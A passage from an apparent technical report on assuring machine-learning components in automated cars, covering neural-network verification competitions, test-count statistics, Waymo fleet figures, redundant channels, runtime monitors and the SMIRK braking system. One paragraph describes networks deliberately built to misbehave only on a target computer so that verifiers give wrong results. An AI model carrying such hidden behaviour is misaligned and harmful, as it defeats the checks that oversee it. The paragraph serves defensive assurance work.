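The first of these conditions is easier to meet when the inputs are a few physical quantities. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers built 45 small neural networks for it, each with 300 neurons. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs, which are scores for possible turn advisories, including "clear of conflict".

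Safety properties are easy to write in these terms. For example, a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching within a certain range of distances. This property covers every combination of inputs in that region, so it is much closer to a safety requirement than robustness around one photograph is.

The researchers wrote ten properties and checked four of them on all 45 networks and six on one network each, 186 checks in total. In the original work, these took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools completed all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. The counterexamples are useful evidence because they give engineers exact situations to examine. The proofs apply to single pieces of advice. They don't show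 that a series of such advice keeps two aircraft apart, which also depends on how the aircraft respond.

### What verifiers can handle now

The results for image networks are more mixed. The table shows how α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2025 competition, performed on seven tasks.

| Task | Network | Time limit per check | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
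| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million parameters | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| YOLO detector | Much reduced, 52×52-pixel images | 5 min or less on average | 61 | 0 | 11 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million parameters, mostly one-bit | 480 s | 0 | 43 | 2 |
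| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | 20 min or less on average | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Factors other than size also make a network hard to check. The tool solved every check on VGG-16, some of which allowed changes to only a single pixel, but it left many unresolved on transformers a thousandth of its size. These percentages don't describe typical photographs, because the organisers of several tasks removed the easy ones.

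The traffic-sign result is the most relevant to the running example, and it is discouraging. The task tested three networks on three photographs each, at five radii from 1 to 15. Only two checks were left unresolved, so at least seven of the nine at radius 1 must have produced a counterexample. If the radius is measured in steps on the 0–255 scale, changes too small for a person to notice can alter these networks' outputs. Such changes may be very unlikely to occur by accident on the road, but a claim that these networks are locally robust would be false.

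*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes broadly similar networks. The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 checks, with an average time limit of 141 seconds. It included the transformer, YOLO and traffic-sign tasks, which were left out in 2025 because too few teams voted for them. In one task, a camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 54 km/h moves 150,000 times as far between frames taken a tenth of a second apart.

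A tool can also report a proof of a property that does not hold. In the 2025 competition, the organisers hid a counterexample in 50 of the checks, and two tools reported proofs for 12 and 18 of them. Another tool reported that the property held in 190 of the 200 checks on 100-class photographs, but at least 19 of these reports were wrong once the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences. That tool's method for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, so an assessor should ask what "verified" means for the tool used.

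Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up in 2026, gives a new reason to ask whether a verifier's results can be trusted. Its two developers built it in about two months, mostly with an AI coding model. Building a verifier this way takes less work but doesn't make its results easier to trust. A good solution would be for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. Kaulen and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

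Even a correct proof may not apply to the network in the car, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of the calculations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes networks built to detect such differences and behave badly only on the target computer. Every verifier tested gave wrong results for these networks. A developer is unlikely to create such a network by accident, but someone could build one deliberately, which matters when a team takes its weights from someone else.

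### Coverage of the network

Since code coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network, researchers have proposed measuring coverage of its neurons instead. In the simplest version, a tester chooses a threshold and measures the share of neurons whose output exceeds it for at least one test image. Stricter versions divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count how many sections the tests reach.

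High neuron coverage supports the claim that the tests produced varied activity inside the network, but it does not show that the outputs were correct or that the images covered the operating conditions. The tester can raise coverage by choosing a lower activation threshold or adding images of random noise. Coverage also counts neurons one at a time, whereas the network's output depends on combinations of neurons, and 1,000 neurons that are each either on or off have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations.

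Neuron coverage is more useful for finding gaps in testing than as a pass mark in a safety case, where it would probably do more harm than good. If images of signs at roadworks activate neurons that no earlier test activated, the team has a reason to collect more such images.

### Explanations of individual outputs

An explanation method estimates which parts of an input led to an output. For instance, an engineer can cover a small patch of an image, run the detector again and record how far its confidence drops. Repeating this across the image gives a heat map. The map can support the claim that the detector relies on the sign rather than on something that often appears near it.

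They are best at revealing faults. If covering the white line on the road lowers the confidence more than covering the sign does, the detector may fail where the line has worn away. The team can test this directly with photographs of junctions that have no line.

A reassuring map is much weaker evidence, since it concerns one image and people may pick the maps that look sensible. It can also be wrong about that image. If the detector can recognise a stop sign from either its shape or its wording, covering only one may have little effect, so neither will appear important on the map. A map centred on the sign also does not show that the detector would distinguish a real stop sign from a picture of one on an advertising board.

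### Components built on vision-language models

Some newer driving models are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction in ordinary words, such as "overtake the van", and produce driving actions and a written commentary. SimLingo is a research model of this kind that drives in the CARLA simulator.

Several kinds of evidence carry over, though most become weaker:

- A **development log** can cover the training for driving, but the team may know little about how another company trained the underlying language model.
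- **Held-out tests** still work, but the test material may have been in that model's enormous training set. Testers also have to sample instructions as well as scenes.
- **Results by condition** remain useful if testers group them by both traffic situation and type of instruction.
- **Robustness tests** on images carry over directly. For language, testers can reword an instruction, but small changes in text are not always small changes in meaning: "stop" and "don't stop" differ by one word.
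- **Explanations** come in a new form, as commentary. A fluent reason is not necessarily the cause of the action, so testers would need to check whether the two agree.

Formally verifying the whole model is not feasible for now. A model with a billion parameters is more than 10,000 times as large as the two small vision transformers in the competition, and the best tool left 75 of the 200 checks on those transformers unresolved. Verifying a small part is more realistic. In one competition task, the networks have about 4,000 parameters and classify sentences that a language model has already turned into 30 numbers each. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 checks on these networks, proving 433 and finding counterexamples for 647. Kaulen and colleagues mention that such a network could filter the inputs to a larger system. In a car, it might block dangerous instructions, but the proof would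 cover only how the network classifies the 30 numbers, not how the language model produces them from the words.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to structure the safety case for such a model. It applies the car industry's usual hazard analysis to nine situations, such as crossing a junction, changing lanes and reversing, to identify what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. It also adds "safe events", which describe what should happen when the instruction is safe. The same words can belong in either group, because "reverse" may be harmless in an empty car park but deadly with a pedestrian behind the car.

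The analysis produces two reusable argument patterns, one for the claim that the model rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary because a model that refused every instruction would satisfy the first claim. Safety cases for conventional components, such as the emergency-braking system SMIRK, do not deal with this hazard.

The proposal is a sensible beginning, but it provides only the structure of an argument, with no new measurements of how often SimLingo accepts a dangerous instruction. The top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, applies only in the simulator. Even the reason for accepting safe instructions is partly to avoid the simulator's penalty points. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and hostile instructions, and conflicts between language and vision, to future work. A safety case for public roads would need measurements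 of how often SimLingo wrongly accepts or rejects instructions in each traffic situation, with each instruction worded in many ways.

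## How much testing does a claimed failure rate need?

A detector that finds all 10,000 stop signs in a test may still miss some on the road. If its true miss rate were 1 in 5,000, it would have about a 14% chance of finding all 10,000 by luck. To support a claimed failure rate, a tester needs to run enough tests that a detector with a higher rate would be unlikely to pass them all.

### The number of tests

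Suppose the detector misses each sign with probability *p*, and each test is independent of the others. It then passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a confidence level *C*, the tester wants this probability to be no higher than 1 − *C*, which gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

At 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. The claim that the detector misses at most 1 sign in 100,000 therefore needs about 300,000 signs without a miss. A car that passed 20 stop signs a day would take about 41 years to pass that many.

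If the detector misses one sign during the test, the tester has to consider the probability of seeing at most one miss. For rare misses, this is *e*^(−*np*) × (1 + *np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 4.74. One miss therefore raises the required *n* from about 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*.

| Misses in the test | Tests needed at 95% confidence | Signs needed for 1 miss in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
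| 0 | 3.00/*p* | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/*p* | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30/*p* | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*p* | 1,051,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/*p* | 1,696,000 |

The tester should choose a row before starting. Suppose a team plans for 300,000 signs, sees one miss and then extends the test to 474,000. A detector exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

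A test that allows no misses is also hard for a good detector to pass. A detector with half the permitted miss rate has only a 22% chance of passing a test of 300,000 signs. To have a 95% chance, a detector needs a miss rate nearly 60 times lower than the permitted one.

The size of the test depends heavily on the detector's target in the fault tree. With the map as a backup, the car could tolerate losing 1 sign in 110, which takes about 330 signs to demonstrate. Without the map, the limit was 1 in 11,000, which takes about 33,000 signs.

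### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

Regulators commonly require that catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems occur less than once in a billion hours. By the same formula, testing a claim that a system meets this requirement takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. This would take about 340,000 years with one unit, or 340 years with a thousand.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours. Just waiting for the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running at once.

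They also considered whether developers could shorten the test by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six recorded stages of repair. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

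Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes 1.3 years. A computer can also process stored images for the stop-sign detector much faster than a car encounters signs, but the benefit is limited because the team still has to collect different signs and establish the right answer for each.

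*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it as results arrive. An assessor with no prior belief who sees a program run for *t* hours without failure should expect an even chance of another *t* failure-free hours. An even chance of surviving the next billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing.

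Strong prior belief could reduce the amount of testing needed, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify such a belief. For example, suppose a development method has produced *n* successful products and no failures. If we began with no knowledge of the method's success rate, the probability that the next product will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will fail.

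They did not regard the billion-hour requirement as absurd, since it corresponds to about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They advised designing the larger system so that it does not need this reliability from its software. For example, British nuclear guidance at the time ruled out assuming a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software.

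These arguments apply to all complex software, including ordinary certified software. They help explain why DO-178C does not convert its levels into failure rates. A learned model makes the problem worse because the assessor has less evidence from requirements and reviews to combine with the test results.

### How far a car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied the test-count formula to whole cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet of automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

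Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating it to within 20% requires observing about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) pointed out that crashes are much more common than deaths. About a million miles could show that an automated car crashes no more often than a human driver, and seat belts and airbags would still protect people in the remaining crashes. Crash counts are therefore a useful early test, but a claim about deaths also needs evidence that the automated car's crashes are no more severe. A car that avoided many minor bumps but sometimes drove through a stop sign at speed could have fewer crashes and more deaths.

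### What the formula assumes

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent, the inputs follow the operational profile and the model stays the same. The last condition means a team can't simply add up results from successive versions of a detector, because each retrained version may fail on different signs.

A detector with an unacceptable miss rate can pass a test based on the wrong operational profile. Suppose a detector misses 1 sign in 2,000 in fog and 1 in a million otherwise. If 2% of real encounters occur in fog, its overall miss rate is 1.1 in 100,000, just above the limit. The detector would have a 4% chance of passing a test of 300,000 signs if 2% of the test images were foggy, but a 64% chance if only 0.1% were.

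Independence fails whenever testers count video frames as separate trials. In the earlier example, the camera took 20 usable frames of each sign, so 300,000 frames cover only 15,000 approaches. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent trials *n* frames are worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of frames in each approach, and *ρ* is the correlation between misses within an approach.

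| Correlation *ρ* | Effective number of trials in 300,000 frames | Miss rate supported if there are no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 103,000 | 1 in 35,000 |
| 0.5 | 29,000 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

A test with no misses can't reveal the correlation, so it is safer to count each approach as one trial. Even this may overstate the evidence if the car passes the same signs every day. If the 15,000 approaches involve only 1,000 signs, and the main causes of misses are lasting ones such as graffiti and hedges, the test may support a miss rate no lower than about 1 in 330.

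### Adding prior evidence

Developers usually know something about a detector before the final test, and Bayesian statistics can take this into account. The usual method needs a complete prior distribution, which specifies how likely each possible failure rate is. Nobody can justify that much detail, and when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on those details.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extend conservative Bayesian inference, which doesn't require the assessor to specify a full prior distribution. The assessor states a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious engineering goal *ε*, and the lowest failure rate that is physically credible. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with these statements gives the least favourable result.

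If the test has no failures, the least favourable distribution puts all the "good" probability exactly at *ε* and all the rest just above the claimed limit *p*. The assessor's confidence that the failure rate is within the limit is then at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Suppose the claim is at most 1 miss in 100,000 signs, and the assessor is already 90% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in a million. After 83,000 signs without a miss, (1 − *ε*)ⁿ is 0.920 and (1 − *p*)ⁿ is 0.436. The confidence in the claim is then 0.828/(0.828 + 0.044), or 95%. With the prior evidence, the test needs 83,000 signs instead of 300,000.

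| Prior confidence in 1 miss per million | Signs without a miss for 95% confidence in 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 571,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the classical test, 95% confidence means that a detector worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing. Here, confidence is the assessor's probability that the claim is true, which is why the assessor in the last row is already confident enough before any testing.

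One miss can undo the benefit. If the detector misses one of the first 83,000 signs and the lowest credible failure rate is 1 in 10 million, the guaranteed confidence drops to about 17%. This is because the least favourable distribution is now one in which a good detector would be almost perfect, so a miss is strong evidence of a bad one. Returning to 95% would take about 541,000 signs in total with no further misses, more than the classical test needs after one miss.

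The method is sound, but much of the evidence must now go toward justifying the prior confidence. By the formula for past successes, a 90% prior would need eight earlier detectors from the same process that all achieved 1 miss in a million. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 3 million signs per detector. Zhao and colleagues suggest a more promising source of prior confidence, verifying simple safety subsystems that do not rely on machine learning, but this supports a claim about the car rather than the detector.

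The records also have to be detailed enough to distinguish false alarms from misses. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that without this distinction, an assessor can make dangerously optimistic claims even when trying to use the logs cautiously. A team testing the stop-sign detector should therefore record the type of every error from the start.

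### Dividing the inputs into cells

Dong and colleagues, whose hazard study of an underwater robot appeared earlier, offer a different way to get more from a limited test set. They test many small variations of each image and weight the results by the operational profile. The quantity they estimate is the probability of misclassification per random input, or pmi:

*λ* = ∫ *I*(*x*) Op(*x*) d*x*

*I*(*x*) is 1 if the model misclassifies input *x* and 0 otherwise, and Op(*x*) is the probability density of that input in real use. Dividing the input space into small cells turns the integral into a sum:

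*λ* = Σ Opᵢ*λᵢ*

*Opᵢ* is the probability that an input falls in cell *i*, and *λᵢ* is the error rate within that cell. For example, if three cells had probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% and error rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the pmi would be 0.09% + 0.08% + 0.2% = 0.37%. The rarest cell would contribute more than half of the total.

The method makes each cell so small that all the inputs in it should have the same correct label. It estimates the cell's probability from the density of collected data nearby, and the model's error rate in the cell by running the model on random points inside it. The cell's label comes from the data it contains or, if it is empty, is the one the model gives most often there.

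Dong and colleagues first tried this on artificial data, in which each input is a point in a square:

| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Average cell error, unweighted | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, the weighted estimate is higher than the unweighted one because the model makes most of its errors where inputs are common. Accounting for this is an advantage of using the operational profile.

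The gap between pmi and the ordinary test error is harder to accept, because the test error is already a direct estimate of pmi if the test points follow the operational profile, as the method assumes. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' robustness. Another likely reason is how the method labels empty cells, since a model that is wrong throughout an empty cell counts as right there. The gap is nearly tenfold for the sparse data, which leave many cells empty, and much smaller for the dense data.

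The upper confidence limit stated for the main example is also questionable. It is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate, which matches the method's formula only if the number listed as the variance is really the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the limit should be about 0.88%. An assessor would need to find out which it is before using the result.

Images require further shortcuts because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers (eight for the underwater robot), estimate the operational profile from these, and test only a random sample of cells. In the simulated underwater study, the method showed an improvement after adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered images.

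They also tested a small wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs, including stop signs. Adversarial training reduced the mean average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80 overall, and from 0.99 to 0.79 for stop signs. The pmi results indicated that this loss of accuracy could outweigh the gain in robustness. The method therefore seems useful for comparing models, but this doesn't show that the absolute failure rates it estimates are accurate.

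Dong and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily learn an accurate operational profile for images from sparse data in so many dimensions, and training sets often have balanced classes instead of realistic proportions. They assume that inputs are spread evenly within each cell and that the estimates are independent, which they admit is hard to justify. For images, they also ignore the uncertainty in the profile and in each cell's error rate. The method covers only classification, so it can't show whether the detector puts a stop sign in the right place or reports it in time.

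### What driverless fleets have shown

Fleets can now supply the distances that seemed out of reach in 2016. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have driven 271 million miles without a human driver and had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%. Together these figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers. Chance could plausibly change a count of 185 by about 14% either way, so it can't explain the difference.

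Waymo reports a larger reduction, 95%, for serious crashes (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). DoNews' *Waymo自动驾驶出租车事故率较人类司机低95%* (2026), an automatically generated news item, dates the data to the end of June and lists reductions of 93% for crashes involving pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

These are the company's own comparisons, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Crash rates may differ between cities, and the title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin.

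The injury figures also depend on how often the cars carry passengers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) finds that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California are without a passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so its injury rate is lower even if it drives no better. This can't explain the lower overall crash rate, and it has little effect on injuries to pedestrians.

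| Claim | Evidence needed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer crashes and injury crashes than human drivers in the areas served | A few million miles and a fair comparison | Well supported overall; weaker for any one city |
| Fewer serious-injury crashes | More miles, because these crashes are rarer | Supported by Waymo's figures |
| Death rate no higher than the 2013 US average | 275 million miles with no deaths, 435 million with one or 578 million with two | Within reach, but not shown by figures that combine deaths with serious injuries |
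| Death rate known to within 20% | 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate | Decades away |
| Less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours without one | About 11 million hours driven, at an assumed 25 miles per hour |

El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's fleet adds about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, the fleet would pass 435 million miles in spring 2027. However, the national death rate includes rural roads, motorways and old cars, so a fair benchmark for new cars on city streets could be lower and require more miles. Waymo's software has also changed as the fleet has accumulated these miles, so the total supports a claim about the current version only alongside an argument that the changes did not make it less safe.

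None of these figures is a component's failure rate. A robotaxi may stop at every junction even if its camera misses some signs, because it can rely on its map or another sensor. Fleet recordings could supply hundreds of thousands of approaches to stop signs for testing the camera's sign detector, but someone would still have to find the misses, for example by comparing the detector's output with a map of known stop signs.

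## What can the rest of the system supply when evidence about the model falls short?

Adding a map to the fault tree reduced the number of signs needed to test the stop-sign detector from about 33,000 to 330. Several design changes like this can reduce what designers must show about a model, but each creates a claim about another part of the system, and that claim needs its own evidence.

| Measure | New claim | Evidence the claim needs |
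|---|---|---|
| Second sensor or other source, such as a map | It rarely fails on the same signs as the detector | Errors of both channels on the same signs; analysis of shared causes |
| Conventional back-up function | It takes over in time and keeps the car safe | The usual records for certified software; timing and braking tests |
| Runtime monitor | It catches the model's dangerous outputs, and the response is safe | Share of real and artificial errors it catches; tests of the response |
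| Out-of-distribution detector | It flags the unfamiliar inputs on which the model would fail | Detection and false-alarm rates on relevant inputs |
| Narrower operational design domain | The car notices when it is about to leave the domain, and stops driving itself safely | Tests of the sensors that measure the conditions; tests of the handover or stop |
| Human check | A person notices the error and corrects it in time | Trials with ordinary users in realistic conditions |

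### Two channels and independence

Suppose the camera's detector and a second source of information each lose 1 stop sign in 100, and the car stops if either reports a sign. It then drives through only if both lose the same sign. For two channels with the same failure probability *p*, the probability of this is

P(both fail) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. If the channels fail independently, *ρ* is 0 and the two probabilities simply multiply.

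| Correlation *ρ* | Both fail, if each fails 1 time in 100 | Both fail, if each fails 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.07 | 1 in 1,260 | 1 in 14,100 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 326 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

A small correlation between channels' failures does the most harm when each channel rarely fails. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 times and their failures have a correlation of 0.07, they fail together about 71 times as often as multiplying their failure rates predicts. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports an experiment that trained image-recognition networks specifically to make different mistakes. The training reduced the correlation, in one case to 0.07, but statistical tests still rejected independence.

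Channels developed independently can still fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose each channel loses 1 sign in 1,000 on an ordinary approach but half of all signs in dense fog, and 2% of approaches are in dense fog. Each channel then loses 1.1% of signs overall, and multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 8,300 as the chance that both lose the same sign. But in fog both lose the same sign a quarter of the time, so the overall rate is 1 in 200.

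Ordinary software has the same problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote programs to the same specification without communicating. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), diversity can still bring significant benefits, but they are usually much smaller than they would be if failures were independent.

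The second channel also saves testing, but only if the team has a good argument that the channels fail independently. The team can then show that each channel loses at most 1 sign in 100, which takes about 300 signs without a loss. Showing directly that the pair loses at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) offers such an argument for a freight train with two obstacle-detection channels. It identifies the pixels each channel's network relies on, tests statistically whether the two sets are independent, and infers that the channels also miss obstacles independently. This inference is doubtful, because two networks can rely on different pixels and still both fail in fog. The paper leaves out shared causes that at least one channel would detect and report, so the remaining danger is a shared cause that neither channel detects.

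An analysis of shared causes therefore needs to accompany the statistics. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two that are easy to overlook. A calibration fault can misalign the data from different sensors while each sensor still appears to work normally, and a software fault can freeze or delay the data before the car combines them. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) recommends two separate channels, each able to drive the car alone, instead of one that fuses all the sensors.

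That is difficult for stop signs, because radar cannot read a sign. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) argues more generally that different sensors preserve different parts of the information. Engineers should therefore judge redundancy by the failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors.

How many signs the car misses also depends on the rule for combining the channels. If two independent channels each miss 1% of signs, the car misses 1 sign in 10,000 when either report is enough to stop it, but about 1 in 50 when it needs both. Requiring both makes false stops rarer, so the right rule depends on whether a missed sign or a false stop is more dangerous.

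### Back-up functions and monitors

A back-up function can be conventional software, which developers can certify in the usual way. In an arrangement called Simplex, a safety layer overrides the learned layer when necessary, for instance by making an emergency stop. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proves that the safety layer can use some of the learned layer's outputs without losing its guarantees, provided those outputs come from functions independent of the one it backs up. The proof assumes that the safety layer is reliable and the brakes work, so the safety case needs evidence for both.

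Conventional software can back up the model well for detecting obstacles, because any solid object in the car's path is a reason to brake. Backing up the detection of stop signs is harder, because the conventional software would have to recognise them.

A runtime monitor checks the model while the car is driving. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use three guards to monitor the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. For the stop-sign detector, the guards could check visibility, whether new images are arriving and whether each reported position is plausible. They might catch a sign that appears to jump 20 metres between frames, but would miss one that the detector never reported.

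Evidence about a monitor is scarce because each trial requires an error by the model. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 99% of dangerous errors, a team needs it to catch about 300 of them without a miss. If the model makes one dangerous error per 1,000 signs, collecting that many takes about 300,000 signs. The team can create errors artificially, but it then has to argue that real errors are similar.

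### Out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) recommends giving the detector a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate.

Even a detector that meets this requirement supports only a limited claim, because an unfamiliar input is not necessarily a dangerous one. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, black ceilings may trigger an alarm in a robot trained in buildings with white ones, although ceiling colour is irrelevant to avoiding collisions. A more serious problem is that the detector may not flag a sign that was in the training data but that the model failed to learn. OOD detectors are also worse at flagging inputs that closely resemble the training data, such as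 a foreign sign that looks much like a familiar one.

False alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of these and 1% of the rest. In 100,000 images, it flags 95 unfamiliar ones and 999 familiar ones, so 91% of its alarms are false. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the car responds. Slowing down may do little harm, but ignoring a wrongly flagged image could make the car miss a pedestrian.

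### Narrower domains and human checks

If the data cover some conditions poorly, engineers can remove those conditions from the operational design domain. For example, a detector that works up to a haze level of 0.5 can find signs at 80 metres only if visibility is at least about 350 metres. The manufacturer could rule out automated driving in thicker fog, but the safety case would then need a claim that the car can recognise such fog.

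The detector in the earlier example of a wrong operational profile missed 11 signs in a million, mostly because of fog. If the car never drove itself in fog, the rate would fall to 1 in a million. If the car failed to recognise fog in a tenth of foggy encounters, the rate would be about 2 in a million, and half of those misses would occur in unrecognised fog. The team would also need evidence that the car can hand over control or stop safely when fog forms during a journey.

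A human check may need no new equipment, but it can leave the driver little time to act. A car travelling at 54 km/h must start braking 50 metres before a sign to stop there comfortably. If an alert sounds at 80 metres, the driver has only two seconds to understand it and start braking. If the detector misses the sign altogether, no alert sounds, so the driver must already be watching the road.

The evidence should therefore come from trials in which ordinary drivers face a failure after a long period without one. They should include a realistic number of false alarms, since Hodge and colleagues warn that too many make operators distrust the system. A low sun can dazzle both the driver and the camera, so drivers are not fully independent of the camera either.

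### SMIRK

SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that combines several of these measures. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for its learned component. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for it, forbids its use in real vehicles. It is designed for a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

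The system works in five steps:

1. A radar tracks an object ahead. If a collision is less than four seconds away, SMIRK examines the latest camera image.
2. A YOLO detector looks for a pedestrian in the image.
3. An OOD detector called an autoencoder compresses the part of the image that contains the supposed pedestrian, then reconstructs it. It learned to do this on the training images, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar object, which SMIRK rejects.
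4. A set of rules rejects physically implausible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the object passes every check, SMIRK brakes with full force.

Requiring all the checks to agree reduces "ghost braking", in which the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues judged that a driver could do almost nothing about ghost braking but could still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK missed. But each check can also wrongly reject a real pedestrian.

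A separate team tested the component on 208,884 images from fewer than 2,000 short scenes. The scenes used three human figures, a cube and a pyramid that did not appear in the training data.

| Measure | Limit | Model alone | Model with OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Misses, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Correct detections, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
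| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The model alone exceeded the limit on false positives. Adding the OOD detector brought them within the limit, but it also rejected many real pedestrians, and misses within 50 metres rose almost 18-fold.

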